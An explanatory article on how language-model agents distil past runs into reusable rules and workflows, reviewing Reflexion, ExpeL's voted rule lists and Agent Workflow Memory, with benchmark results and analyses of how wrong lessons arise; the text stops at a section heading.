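# How language-model agents distil past runs into reusable rules and workflows

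## What a distilled lesson is and where it comes from

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model picks actions one at a time in an environment such as a web browser, a code shell or a simulated house. The model's weights stay fixed after training, so an agent that has just spent forty steps finding its way around a website starts the next task there without what it found, unless its prompt includes a record of the first run or a text made from that record. Since 2023, researchers have built systems that automate this process. A model reads the records of past runs and writes short texts from them, which the agent receives on later tasks.

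An episode is one attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the full record of that attempt (observations, reasoning, actions and final outcome). A lesson is any text that a model writes from trajectories for later use. Distillation here means writing lessons, which doesn't change any model's weights, though elsewhere in machine learning it means training one model on another's output. A lesson may be a rule of a sentence or two, a workflow (a named, ordered routine with placeholders) or an entry in a playbook (a long, structured collection kept in the agent's prompt). Researchers study which lessons help on new tasks, how wrong lessons arise and persist, and what happens when lessons conflict.

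### A mug and a desk lamp

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, print two attempts by an agent at the task "examine the mug with the desklamp". The setting is a bedroom in ALFWorld, a household simulator that runs on text commands. The room has two desks, six drawers and six shelves. The first attempt went like this, with most of the searching left out:

| Action | Reply from the simulator |
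|---|---|
| open drawer 6 | a keychain |
| go to desk 1 | a credit card, a desk lamp, a laptop, a mug, a pen, a pencil |
| take mug 1 from desk 1 | the agent now holds the mug |
| go to desk 1 | Nothing happens |
| go to desk 2 | an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug, two pencils |
| use desklamp 1 | Nothing happens |
| use desklamp 1 | Nothing happens |

The episode failed because the agent tried to switch on the lamp from desk 2 when the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded in three actions.

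A rule distilled from these two trajectories could read: "To examine an object with a lamp, hold the object and switch the lamp on at the place where the lamp stands." A workflow from the same material would have slots:

> **Examine {object} with {lamp}.** (1) Search until you have seen both {object} and {lamp}, and note where {lamp} is. (2) Take {object}. (3) Go to where {lamp} is. (4) Use {lamp}.

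Workflows in published systems hold more than this. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) store a goal description and, for each step, the page state, the agent's reasoning and an executable action. They prompt the model to replace specific values such as "dry cat food" with placeholders such as "{product-name}".

### The agent loop, and retries with notes

The agent in that bedroom used the loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and picks an action a_t based on its context, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t), which is everything it has seen and done so far in the episode. ReAct also lets the agent write thoughts, which are free text added to the context that changes nothing in the environment. In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues put one to six example trajectories into the prompt of a frozen model.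 On two benchmarks, this agent beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 and 10 percentage points. The agent receives a lesson the same way it receives those examples, as text added to its context.

In Reflexion, an actor attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a self-reflection model reads the trajectory and the score and writes a note on what went wrong. The environment then resets, and the actor retries the task with the note in its prompt. The memory holds only the last one to three notes. The evaluator can be crude. On ALFWorld, one version stopped any run in which the agent got the same reply to the same action more than three times or took more than 30 actions. With this evaluator, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over twelve rounds of retries. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Shinn and colleagues stopped after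 four rounds because the score had not improved and the notes were not helpful.

Those results date from 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) reran Reflexion with three recent models driving the agent. On WebShop, Reflexion scored about 7 to 12 points above plain ReAct with all three. The earlier WebShop failure was therefore probably due in large part to the models of the time.

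A Reflexion note still serves only one task. In the note on the failed mug attempt, the agent planned to go to desk 1 and find the lamp there, which would be useless or misleading in any other room. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls such methods stateless because nothing carries over from one task to the next. Pooling the notes may not fix this. When Zhao and colleagues added them to ExpeL's distillation step, which maintains a list of rules by voting, success on Wikipedia questions fell from 39% to 29%, hardly better than the 28% of an agent with no memory. They suspect that some of the notes contained invented explanations.

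### From past runs to a lesson in six steps

Systems that carry lessons across tasks differ greatly in detail, but nearly all of them follow the same pipeline. The symbols below follow Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, without the time indices.

1. **Collect runs.** The agent attempts a task τ and leaves a trajectory e.
2. **Judge them.** Each trajectory gets an outcome y, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The store of past runs, M, holds the triples (τ, e, y).
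3. **Distil.** A distiller φ, in most systems a language model with a fixed prompt, reads a set H of records from M and writes a lesson: s = φ(H).
4. **Merge.** The system adds the new lesson to the store of lessons, S. It may simply append, or it may filter, prune and rewrite what is already there. Merging of this kind is called consolidation.
5. **Select.** For a new task, a retrieval step R picks what goes into the prompt, within a budget B: C = R(τ, M ∪ S, B). Some systems skip the choice and put in every lesson.
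6. **Apply.** The agent acts on the task and the retrieved context, e ~ π(· | τ, C), where π is the agent's policy. The new trajectory can then go back into step 1.

Errors can enter before the distiller runs. Some environments report whether a run succeeded, but in others a model has to judge, and it can be wrong. Reflexion's programming experiments, in which the agent judged its solutions with unit tests it had written, give an idea of how much such errors matter. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, about 1.4% of the solutions that passed these tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another such set, 16.3% of the passing solutions were wrong, and Reflexion lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%.

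The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) distinguishes reflection, which corrects errors within one trajectory, from abstraction, which looks for patterns across many. One form of abstraction compares successful trajectories with failed ones to find where a strategy stops working. *Learning How to Remember* (2026) describes raw trajectories as long, noisy and full of low-level detail, and its method prunes redundant steps before distillation. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that a written summary takes one extra model call per trajectory. Pasting in the unchanged history takes none, but it soon fills the context window.

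### One label for many actions

The third step is the hard one. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines a setting in which the distiller has only the task, the trajectory and one binary outcome, with no reference solution or expert explanation of the result. The outcome label covers the whole trajectory, which may contain dozens of actions, so the distiller must guess which actions produced the outcome and under which conditions they would produce it again. Identifying the responsible actions is known in reinforcement learning as credit assignment, which Shinn and colleagues had already named as the reason useful notes are hard to write.

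After failing the task in Shinn and colleagues' mug example, the agent wrote in its note that it should have looked for the lamp first and the mug second. Shinn and colleagues accept that diagnosis in their caption, but on the successful retry the agent took the mug first and used the lamp afterwards. The order made no difference because both were on the same desk. The note helped because it included an incidental detail, "desk 1". A distiller that dropped this detail and kept the general part, as distillers are supposed to do, would have stored the rule "find the lamp before the object", which would not have prevented the failure.

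Comparing a failure with a success on the same task narrows down the possible reasons for the different outcomes but doesn't settle which is right. The second mug attempt differed from the first in at least three ways, of which only the last is worth making into a rule: the agent skipped the drawers, never visited desk 2, and used the lamp where it stood.

A distiller can pick the right actions but still guess the conditions wrong. Lee and colleagues found an example in a rule that ExpeL's method had distilled from successful runs. Under this rule, a lamp task is complete once the lamp is on and the object is at the lamp's location, either on the surface or in the agent's hand. But ALFWorld requires the agent to hold the object. An agent with this rule switched on a lamp beside a vase, declared the task finished and failed. Without memory, the same agent had solved that task in all three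 attempts.

A run labelled a success can also contain mistakes. Luo, Wang and colleagues give a constructed example in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, where a coding agent adapts a repository to a new version of a library. The agent first replaces an old function everywhere, which passes a targeted test but breaks something else. It then reverts the change, adds a small local wrapper and runs the full test suite, which passes. The whole run counts as a success, including the bad patch. Its trace therefore has to be sorted into incidental details, edits that make sense only in that repository, and a debugging strategy worth keeping.

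### Offline and online memory

A system builds offline memory before testing and then freezes it. The agent has the same lessons for every test task, so the order of the tasks does not matter, and researchers can inspect the memory before the agent uses it. Online memory changes after each task. *Agent Workflow Memory*, by Wang and colleagues, uses both. Its online agent starts with no workflows, attempts a test task, and asks a model whether the attempt succeeded. If the model judges that it did, the agent distils the attempt into workflows for the next task.

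Online memory needs no training tasks and is closer to how a deployed agent would have to learn, but it can carry mistakes from one task to the next. A false verdict on task 5 can become a lesson that shapes the run on task 6, whose trajectory then feeds the next lesson. Offline memory can be built over several passes. Wang and colleagues, in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, update memory over ten rounds of training tasks and freeze it only for the test after each round.

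*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares distilling the same trajectories all at once with distilling them in small batches. Since only the schedule varies, any difference in scores comes from the updating rather than the trajectories.

### Two baselines

The no-memory baseline is the same agent on the same tasks with no stored experience. It has become harder to beat as models have improved. On ALFWorld, Zhao and colleagues measured 40% success for ReAct without memory in 2023, and Lee and colleagues measured 94% in 2026. With a baseline that high, lessons can fix only a few more tasks but can break many that already succeed. An average success rate hides this breakage, so Lee and colleagues report both Gain, the share of previously failed tasks that succeed with memory, and Regression, the share of previously solved tasks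 that fail with it. Agents' results also vary from run to run. When Lee and colleagues reran their agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved before (averaged over eight test suites), so a Regression of that size is not evidence that lessons do harm.

The raw-trajectory baseline gives the agent the trajectories themselves instead of lessons. Without it, nobody can tell whether a gain came from distillation or just from having relevant experience in the prompt. Results from Wang and colleagues on WebShop, with Qwen3-Coder-Next as the backbone, show why it is useful to run both this baseline and one without memory. ReAct without memory succeeded on 36.0% of held-out tasks, the agent with stored lessons on 38.3%, and the agent with stored trajectories on 50.7%, so distillation lost most of the benefit of the experience. This does not always happen. On ALFWorld with a weaker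 backbone, Llama-4-Scout, the two kinds of memory performed about equally, at 42.7% for lessons and 41.6% for trajectories.

We can expect raw trajectories to do well on benchmarks like these, because an old trajectory is nearly a solution when test tasks repeat a few types. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's success on ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and found that the interleaved reasoning contributed little. On less similar tasks, an old trajectory can hurt. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that received a trajectory from a different benchmark, copied commands that did not fit and ended in runtime errors. Given a general lesson instead (in essence, read the evaluation code before improving the model), the agent solved the task. This is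 one hand-picked case, but people distil trajectories precisely to help with tasks that differ from past ones. Zhang and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of distilled memory, grant that raw histories grow without limit and that transfer will eventually need abstraction.

### The test environments

Eight environments supply most of the evidence.

- **ALFWorld**, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, has six types of household task, with test sets in rooms the agent has seen in training and rooms it has not; a failed command brings only "Nothing happens", with no reason given.
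- **ScienceWorld** is a text simulation of school science experiments, such as melting a substance or testing whether it conducts electricity.
- **WebShop** asks the agent to buy a product that matches a written request, with partial credit for a partial match and success only for a full one.
- **WebArena** has 812 tasks on five working websites, among them a shop, a forum and a map, and checks whether the agent achieved the requested result.
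- **Mind2Web** has the agent predict each next action in a web task of fixed length, with separate tests for new tasks, new websites and new domains.
- **AppWorld** sets everyday chores, such as ordering goods or paying a friend, which the agent carries out by writing code against the interfaces of simulated apps.
- **HotpotQA** consists of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, which the agent finds with simple search and lookup commands.
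- **ARC-AGI** consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a transformation of coloured grids from a few examples; Zhang and colleagues built a version, ARC-AGI Stream, in which every puzzle belongs to a known family and has a known solution.

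## ExpeL: a list of rules kept by voting

ExpeL, short for Experiential Learning, builds an offline memory from a list of general rules, which Zhao and colleagues call insights, and a store of successful runs. A language model writes the list by reading past runs a few at a time. After each reading, it may add a rule, rewrite one, or vote one up or down. The system works in three stages: gathering runs, distilling rules, and testing. Each stage finishes before the next starts, so voting ends before any agent acts on a rule.

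### Gathering runs with retries

The agent works through a set of training tasks with the ReAct loop and retries failed ones with Reflexion notes, at most three times per task. Each attempt ends after a fixed number of steps (7 on HotpotQA, 15 on WebShop, 20 on ALFWorld). The system stores every trajectory, including failed ones.

Retries add successes to the store and produce pairs of runs on the same task, one failed and one successful, for the distiller to compare. If the agent solves a task on its third attempt, that task yields two pairs. If it succeeds on the first attempt, the task yields no pairs, and the run is used only in the later search for common patterns. In the published algorithm, a task that the agent never solves contributes nothing to the rules, so the list is unlikely to cover what made the hardest tasks difficult.

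### From runs to rules

GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) distils the rules, while the weaker GPT-3.5 acts in the environment. Starting from an empty list, GPT-4 first reads the pairs of failed and successful runs one by one to identify what the agent did wrong in the failed run and right in the successful one. It then reads batches of eight successful runs from different tasks (four on WebShop) to identify practices they share. Each call has the form S ← φ(c, S), where c is a pair or a batch and S is the current list, so the model always receives its earlier rules along with the new runs.

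The model replies with at most four operations, and no more than one on any existing rule. The prompt gives these conditions for using them:

| Operation | When to use it | Effect on the rule's count |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | a new rule would differ greatly from the existing ones and help on other tasks | starts at 2 |
| EDIT | an existing rule is not general enough or could be better | +1 |
| UPVOTE | an existing rule is strongly relevant to the task | +1 |
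| DOWNVOTE | an existing rule contradicts, resembles or duplicates another rule | −1 |

A rule leaves the list when its count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues chose this design because even a successful run can contain poor moves that mislead the model that distils the rules. With a count, later readings can correct a mistaken one.

EDIT raises a rule's count as well as changing its text, so the rewritten rule keeps the votes the model gave the old wording. The prompt also requires rules to be general and concise and never to mention the runs. This makes them easier to reuse, but they no longer show where they came from or, often, when they apply.

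According to an independent review of the code that Zhao and colleagues released, the voting operations are called AGREE and REMOVE, and REMOVE takes three points off a rule instead of one when the list is over-full. A single REMOVE vote can then delete a new rule, whatever the reason for the vote. The program also ignores an ADD that repeats the text of an existing rule, and any operation on a rule that doesn't exist.

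Zhao and colleagues print example lists of 13 rules for HotpotQA, 20 for ALFWorld and 15 for WebShop. Most of the rules are advice a sensible person might give without having seen the environment, such as rephrasing a search that finds nothing or checking a product's price before buying it. A few contain something learned from the environment, such as an ALFWorld rule that advises looking for a pan on a stove burner or countertop before trying cabinets and drawers. On a task that required a pan, the agent with the rules tried the burners first and found a pan there, whereas plain ReAct searched countertops, cabinets and drawers until it failed.

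### One rule's count, followed through

This invented example uses ExpeL's arithmetic. Suppose the distiller reads the two mug-and-lamp runs from the previous section and adds the wrong lesson, "Find the lamp before you look for the object". The table shows two possible outcomes of the voting.

| Call | If the model turns against the rule | Count | If the model keeps approving it | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
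| 1 | ADD | 2 | ADD | 2 |
| 2 | The model reads successes in which the agent took the object first, and adds an opposite rule. It leaves this one alone. | 2 | The model reads the same successes, notices that a lamp was important in all of them, and chooses UPVOTE. | 3 |
| 3 | DOWNVOTE, because the two rules contradict each other | 1 | EDIT, to "Locate any light source before the object" | 4 |
| 4 | DOWNVOTE again, for the same reason | 0, deleted | DOWNVOTE, because another rule also deals with lamps | 3 |

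In the right column, the wrong rule ends with a count of 3 and goes into the prompt for every test task. It lost one point because it overlapped with another rule, not because it was wrong. Both columns use the same runs and differ only in how the model interpreted them.

How well the count keeps good rules and removes bad ones depends on how often the model judges correctly. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vote on a rule is a downvote with probability p, independently of the other votes. If voting went on forever, the rule would certainly be deleted for p ≥ 1/2, and would be deleted with probability (p/(1−p))² for smaller p. At p = 0.3 that probability is about 18%, so a bad rule that the model wrongly approves in seven votes out of ten will probably stay, and a good rule that it wrongly downvotes in three votes out of ten has the same 18% chance of deletion.

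In practice, the voting is much shorter than that. With 50 HotpotQA training questions in batches of eight, the second pass has at most seven calls, and a rule can receive only one vote per call. The votes also aren't independent. The same model reads the same rule each time, so if it accepted the rule once, it will probably accept it again.

### What the agent receives at test time

For a new task, the agent's prompt contains every rule, whatever its vote count. The count affects at most the order of the rules. The released code sorts them by count, and the WebShop prompt includes a note that the most important rules come first. Apart from its position, a rule one vote from deletion looks the same to the agent as one the model has endorsed many times.

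The prompt also contains successful runs from the training tasks. The system converts the description of the new task into a vector, compares it with the vectors of past tasks, and retrieves the closest matches, up to six runs on HotpotQA and two on ALFWorld and WebShop. These replace the fixed, hand-picked examples in the ReAct prompt. The agent then has one attempt at the task. The additional text increased the average number of tokens per run on HotpotQA from about 1,300 with ReAct to about 4,300 with ExpeL.

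### The results of 2023

Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments in July and August 2023, with GPT-3.5 as the acting agent. They used 100 questions from HotpotQA, 134 tasks from ALFWorld and 100 from WebShop. In each environment they trained on one half of the tasks and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. Compared with ReAct without memory, ExpeL raised the success rate from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. On WebShop, the average partial-credit score rose only from 0.665 to 0.701.

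The ExpeL paper also compares ExpeL with Reflexion, which retries the test tasks themselves. After three retries, Reflexion reached 40% on HotpotQA and 54% on ALFWorld, while ExpeL reached 39% and 59% in a single attempt. This is a strong result for cross-task memory, since a Reflexion agent knows which test tasks it has just failed. On WebShop, ExpeL only approached the lower end of Reflexion's results.

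Some of the HotpotQA gain may come from agents guessing more often. One rule was to consider, after several fruitless searches, that the answer might be in text the agent had already seen. Agents with this rule tended to end with their best guess, whereas ReAct agents often answered "Unknown". The benchmark marks "Unknown" as wrong, so a guess can only help the score. The same rule could do harm in a deployment where a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

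These figures are out of date. When Wang and colleagues reran ExpeL on ALFWorld with three recent backbone models, its scores ranged from 22 points below ReAct to 24 points above. Lee and colleagues tested an adapted version that distils only from successes. It averaged 80.3% over eight test suites, compared with 79.5% without memory.

### Rules against retrieved runs

ExpeL gives the agent both rules and trajectories, so Zhao and colleagues also tested each alone. The version with only retrieved trajectories is a raw-trajectory baseline.

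| Memory | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 28% | 40% |
| Rules only | 36% | 50% |
| Retrieved runs only | 31% | 55% |
| Both | 39% | 59% |

Rules helped more than past runs on HotpotQA, while past runs helped more on ALFWorld. On WebShop the two were nearly equal, at 37% and 38%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' different demands. HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions vary, but advice on how to search applies to most of them. ALFWorld's household tasks depend on exact sequences of commands, which an agent can copy from a past run.

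The breakdown of ALFWorld results by task type supports this explanation. On tasks that involve heating an object, ReAct succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 12% with the rules alone and 43% with retrieved runs. On lamp tasks like the one with the mug, ReAct and the agent with only rules both scored 0%, while the agent scored 17% with retrieved runs and 39% with both. A printed ReAct run on such a task suggests why. The agent found a mug, typed "examine mug 1" and got no result, because the task required it to pick up the mug and then switch on the lamp. The closest rule in the ALFWorld list is to physically interact with an item that needs examining. That rule is correct but doesn't include the commands to use, which any successful run does.

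On cleaning tasks, however, adding retrieved runs lowered the agent's success rate from 87% with rules alone to 74%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the most similar runs with randomly chosen successful ones, the full system's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 59% to 42.5%, below the 50% that the agent achieved with rules alone.

The case for the rules looks weaker in later work. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, a different group (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) damaged one part of ExpeL's memory at a time and measured how much success fell. With GPT-4o as the backbone, removing the retrieved runs or replacing them with irrelevant ones lowered success a lot on most tasks. Removing the rules, or replacing them with irrelevant ones or strings of symbols, changed little. The pattern held for Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and for Claude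 Sonnet 4.6. The group also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced a Qwen3 model's output on ALFWorld, and found that the rules consistently had little influence.

One of their interventions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they corrupted each rule by replacing only some of its words with error markers. Most of the advice stayed readable, so an agent could reasonably go on following it. Replacing the rules with symbols avoids this problem, and the results were much the same. On question answering, however, the trajectories also mattered little. Qwen3-32B correctly answered 62 of 100 questions from the 2WikiMultiHopQA benchmark with ExpeL's full memory, 64 with symbols in place of rules, and 63 with irrelevant trajectories.

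This conflicts with the 2023 result on HotpotQA, where adding rules to retrieved runs raised the score by eight points. The most likely reason is the difference in backbone model. Advice to rephrase a failed search may have helped GPT-3.5, but a stronger model does it unprompted. Rules can still cause failures on particular tasks, even if they make little difference on average. Lee and colleagues examined 101 tasks that their agent reliably solved without memory and failed with ExpeL, and traced 31 of the failures to a wrong rule, more than for any other method they compared.

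### What went into the rules

On HotpotQA, where rules had helped most, Zhao and colleagues varied how ExpeL obtained them:

| Source of the rules | Success on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, from pairs and batches (standard ExpeL) | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 as the distiller | 32% |
| Written by hand | 32% |
| GPT-4, with Reflexion notes added to its input | 29% |

The paper compares these scores with ReAct's 28%. But it describes the agents as variants of ExpeL, so they presumably kept the retrieved runs, and retrieved runs alone had scored 31%. Against that baseline, the hand-written rules and those from GPT-3.5 each added about one percentage point, and the rules distilled with notes did slightly worse than no rules.

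GPT-3.5 was also worse at following the instructions for the four operations and invented more, so its score reflects poor list-keeping as well as poor lessons. The hand-written list is a weak baseline. Zhao and colleagues wrote its ten rules after studying the agent's mistakes, and about half of them forbid specific blunders, such as inventing new commands, putting several actions on one line or asking the user for help. GPT-4's rules are mostly about strategy. They beat this one list, but that is little evidence of how they would compare with a list written by an expert.

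Later work supports Zhao and colleagues' suspicion that some Reflexion notes contained invented explanations. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old Reflexion logs from ALFWorld, in which GPT-3.5 had written the notes. In 16 of the 50 rooms where the agent had needed at least one note, it kept writing nearly the same note after each failure. None of the 121 notes from those rooms named the task's object. When the task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, all 14 notes discussed a tomato and a microwave. A distiller that reads such notes alongside the runs is given confident descriptions of events that didn't happen. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini, its notes always named the right object, so this kind of error depended largely on the model, but the agent still solved only 2 of the 16 rooms.

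Retries were still useful for gathering runs. An agent that distilled rules from ReAct runs without retries beat ReAct on HotpotQA but fell short of full ExpeL. It had fewer successes to learn from and no pairs of failed and successful runs on the same task to compare, and the experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the gap. Rules distilled only from the hand-picked examples in the prompt gave no advantage over ReAct.

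Zhao and colleagues did not test the voting itself, for example by comparing it with a list to which the model can only add, so their results don't show how much the counts contribute.

### From HotpotQA to FEVER

To test whether the rules helped on other tasks, Zhao and colleagues adapted the HotpotQA rules to FEVER, a benchmark in which the agent decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information. GPT-4 received the rules with their counts, plus a few worked examples from FEVER, and wrote one short paragraph of instructions for the new task. The acting agent received that paragraph and the same fixed examples, with no retrieved runs.

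ReAct scored 63% on FEVER. Adding the paragraph that GPT-4 wrote from the HotpotQA rules raised this to 70% when GPT-4 had seen FEVER examples, but only to 65%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, when it had not. The 2-point gain from the HotpotQA rules alone could be due to chance, and the other 5 points appeared only when GPT-4 had seen the new task.

ExpeL lacks a control in which GPT-4 writes a paragraph of advice from the FEVER examples alone, without any rules from HotpotQA. That paragraph might also have helped, so the seven points could come from the old rules, from what a strong model can draw from the new examples, or from both. The prompt wording also changed, from letting the agent use the rules as references on HotpotQA to making it mandatory to follow the instructions closely on FEVER.

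The two benchmarks are also similar, since in both the agent searches Wikipedia with the same commands and a limit of seven steps. In its paragraph, GPT-4 recommends precise queries, synonyms, smaller sub-questions and a final check, which would suit almost any search task. The experiment is evidence that advice on searching Wikipedia can help with another Wikipedia task after some adaptation. It doesn't show whether rules from one environment help in a different one, such as whether rules for web search help with household tasks, and ExpeL keeps a separate list for each environment.

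### Voting as a way to settle contradictions

DOWNVOTE is the only operation that can remove a rule, and in the prompt it covers both contradictory and duplicate rules. When two rules contradict each other, at most one holds in any given case, so the model has to choose. Duplicates may both be right, and the repetition is evidence for them, since the model reached the same lesson twice. ExpeL subtracts a point in both situations, so a low count can mean either that a rule is doubtful or that it is so well supported that it keeps turning up.

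*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) treats duplicates in the opposite way. In the system it describes, built at IBM, a model merges lessons that give essentially the same advice, and each merged lesson has a count of the originals it combines. This count, called support, rises with repetition and never falls.

The prompt's definition of DOWNVOTE includes rules that contradict other rules, but it also omits rules that contradict the run the model is reading. Zhao and colleagues describe the operation more broadly in their paper, as disagreement with a rule, and GPT-4 may well have used it that way. But a model that followed the prompt literally would not downvote a rule just because a run refuted it.

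Contradictory rules can survive the whole process. The printed WebShop list has a rule against "being overly specific" in a search, because this may limit the results, and five places further down, a rule to include all the task's requirements in the query, even the price range. Each is probably right some of the time, depending on how many products match. It would make sense to add to each rule the condition under which it applies. EDIT allows this, but the demand for general rules discourages it. A downvote can only push one of the rules towards deletion. Since neither was deleted, the shopping agent gets both and has to resolve the conflict itself. Redundant rules can survive too, and the HotpotQA list has two about keeping the attributes of different entities separate that differ in little but wording.

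The more basic weakness is that a vote records the model's opinion of a rule. ExpeL cannot compare runs made with a rule to runs made without it, because the agent gathers all its training runs before any rules exist. If a rule leads agents into a new kind of mistake, that mistake will only appear at test time, when the list is frozen.

Jayaram and colleagues describe a mistake of this sort. Many runs on AppWorld had led to the same advice, to keep reading paged results until a page has fewer items than the page limit. That works only if the agent knows the limit. An agent with the rule assumed the limit was 20 when the default was 5, so it took the first page, which had five items, for the last one and failed a task that it had solved without memory. The team rewrote the rule by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page comes back empty, and the agent solved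 the task again. They conclude that support measures how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is correct.

They credit ExpeL with letting the model vote a rule out, which their own system does not allow. Voting probably would not have caught this rule, though. It was a natural reading of many runs, so a model voting on those same runs would have had good reason to approve it. Dixit and colleagues make a related argument that a false rule becomes entrenched once it collects two approving votes, and then affects every task. ExpeL's vote counts support this, since such a rule has a count of 4 and needs four downvotes to be removed, but Dixit and colleagues did not test the argument on ExpeL.

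Votes can instead be based on measurements. *When Rules Learn* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for searching Chinese court cases in which a model writes rules for rewording search queries and tries out combinations of them on 100 development queries. To drop a rule, the model first answers seven times whether any rule should go. If most answers are yes, it names a candidate seven times, and a rule is dropped only if it wins a majority. The model sees the measured scores of every tested combination when it votes. It also sees the rules it has already eliminated and must not write similar ones, whereas nothing in ExpeL's prompt would stop the distiller from adding a deleted rule again.

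When gpt-oss-120b ran the process, the final rules found 61.6% of the relevant cases on average, slightly more than the 60.5% found by rules that human experts wrote. This takes up to 500 steps and a benchmark that can score every trial automatically, while ExpeL needs only one model call per pair or batch. Measured scores did not make the voting reliable either. The rules the models kept were generally better than those they dropped, but gpt-oss-120b also dropped several that performed almost as well as the best ones it kept. The much smaller Qwen3-4B dropped almost none and ended with about 38 rules, although Tao and colleagues had asked it for around six.

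## Agent Workflow Memory: step-by-step routines from successful runs

ExpeL's rule about examining objects left out the commands that lamp tasks require. Its stored runs included those commands, but they were mixed in with the details of other tasks. Wang and colleagues built Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) for web agents in 2024. It distils successful runs into workflows meant to keep the commands and drop the details.

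### What a workflow contains

An AWM workflow consists of a goal description and a series of steps. Each step contains a page description, the agent's reasoning and an executable action. In the last step of one example, the page shows order {id}, the agent reasons that it has found the order and can finish, and the action is `stop()`.

The distiller's prompt asks for sequences of at least two actions that recur across tasks. An instruction like "Buy dry cat food on Amazon and deliver to my address" is unlikely to come up twice, but many tasks involve searching for a product on Amazon, so the model should write a workflow for the search alone, with "{product-name}" in place of "dry cat food". One workflow distilled from Mind2Web begins by saying that the agent is on Amazon's search results page, and then lists four actions:

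| Page element | Action |
|---|---|
| Search box | TYPE {search-term} |
| "Go" button | CLICK |
| "Sort by" menu | CLICK |
| {sort-option} | CLICK |

The opening phrase is a simple applicability condition. The workflows that Wang and colleagues print from WebArena have none.

Placeholders don't replace every detail that is specific to one run. In a published workflow for the WebArena forum, the agent opens the list of forums with `click('42')`, where 42 is the number that the browser software gave to that link during one run. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, point out that these numbers can change whenever a page reloads, so an agent that copies the workflow literally instead of looking up the current number may click on something else. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for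 Agentic Tasks*, found other traces of specific runs when they reran AWM on the shopping site. One workflow was labelled as a search for gaming accessories, though most of its steps would have suited any product, and another combined searching for a product with adding it to a wish list.

The agent can also build new workflows from earlier ones. On WebArena's map site, it first distilled a workflow called "find a place by its name". In a later task that required a place's zip code, the agent followed this workflow to find the place, took further steps to get the code, and distilled the whole run into a new workflow, "get the zip code of a place". The new workflow contains the old steps as text, so it would also contain any mistakes in them.

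### Learning offline and online

In offline mode, AWM puts all the training examples for a website into one prompt, and the model writes a set of workflows from them. When human annotators supply the examples, as in Mind2Web, nobody has to guess whether they are correct.

In online mode, a judge model evaluates each test run as it finishes. If it judges the run on task t successful, the system distils the run into one or more workflows w_t and adds them to the memory: M_{t+1} = M_t + {w_t}. If it judges the run a failure, the memory doesn't change.

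Wang and colleagues keep a separate memory for each website. On the map site, most of the improvement came in the first 40 or so tasks, after which the success rate levelled off.

### When the judge passes a failed run

If the judge labels a failed run a success, AWM distils that run into a workflow that looks like any other. Hajimiri and colleagues measured how often this happened by comparing the judge's verdicts with the benchmark's. The table shows the share of distillations that started from a failed run.

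| WebArena site | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 49.5% | 52.3% |
| Shop administration | 42.1% | 42.0% |
| Forum | 10.9% | 19.1% |

On the shopping site, the Gemini agent solved about 77 of 187 tasks, and the judge triggered about 106 distillations, about 52 of them from failed runs. If each distillation corresponds to one task, the judge wrongly passed almost half of the 110 or so failures. The same judge would do more harm with a weaker agent, which would fail more often. If the agent solved only 20% of the tasks and the judge's error rates stayed the same, almost three quarters of the distillations would come from failed runs.

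A stronger judge model may not solve this, because the judge receives the agent's reasoning and final answer, and in some set-ups the last state of the browser, but not the pages in between. If an agent adds up the orders on the first page of a list and misses the second page, its report can look as convincing as a correct one.

A workflow from a failed run can still be useful, for example if the agent reached the right page and then misread it. The percentages in the table are therefore an upper limit on how many workflows are wrong because of the judge. But workflows from real successes can mislead too. One task was to buy the highest-rated ceiling light with a budget above $1,000. The agent retrieved a workflow for buying the highest-rated product, which consisted of sorting the results and clicking on the top one. It bought the wrong light because the workflow had no steps for checking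 tied ratings or the price condition, and more placeholders would not have added them. An agent without memory checked both and bought the right light.

AWM has no way to remove a bad workflow. Its check for duplicates doesn't keep out a wrong workflow that differs from all the others. ExpeL's distiller can at least downvote a rule.

### The results of 2024

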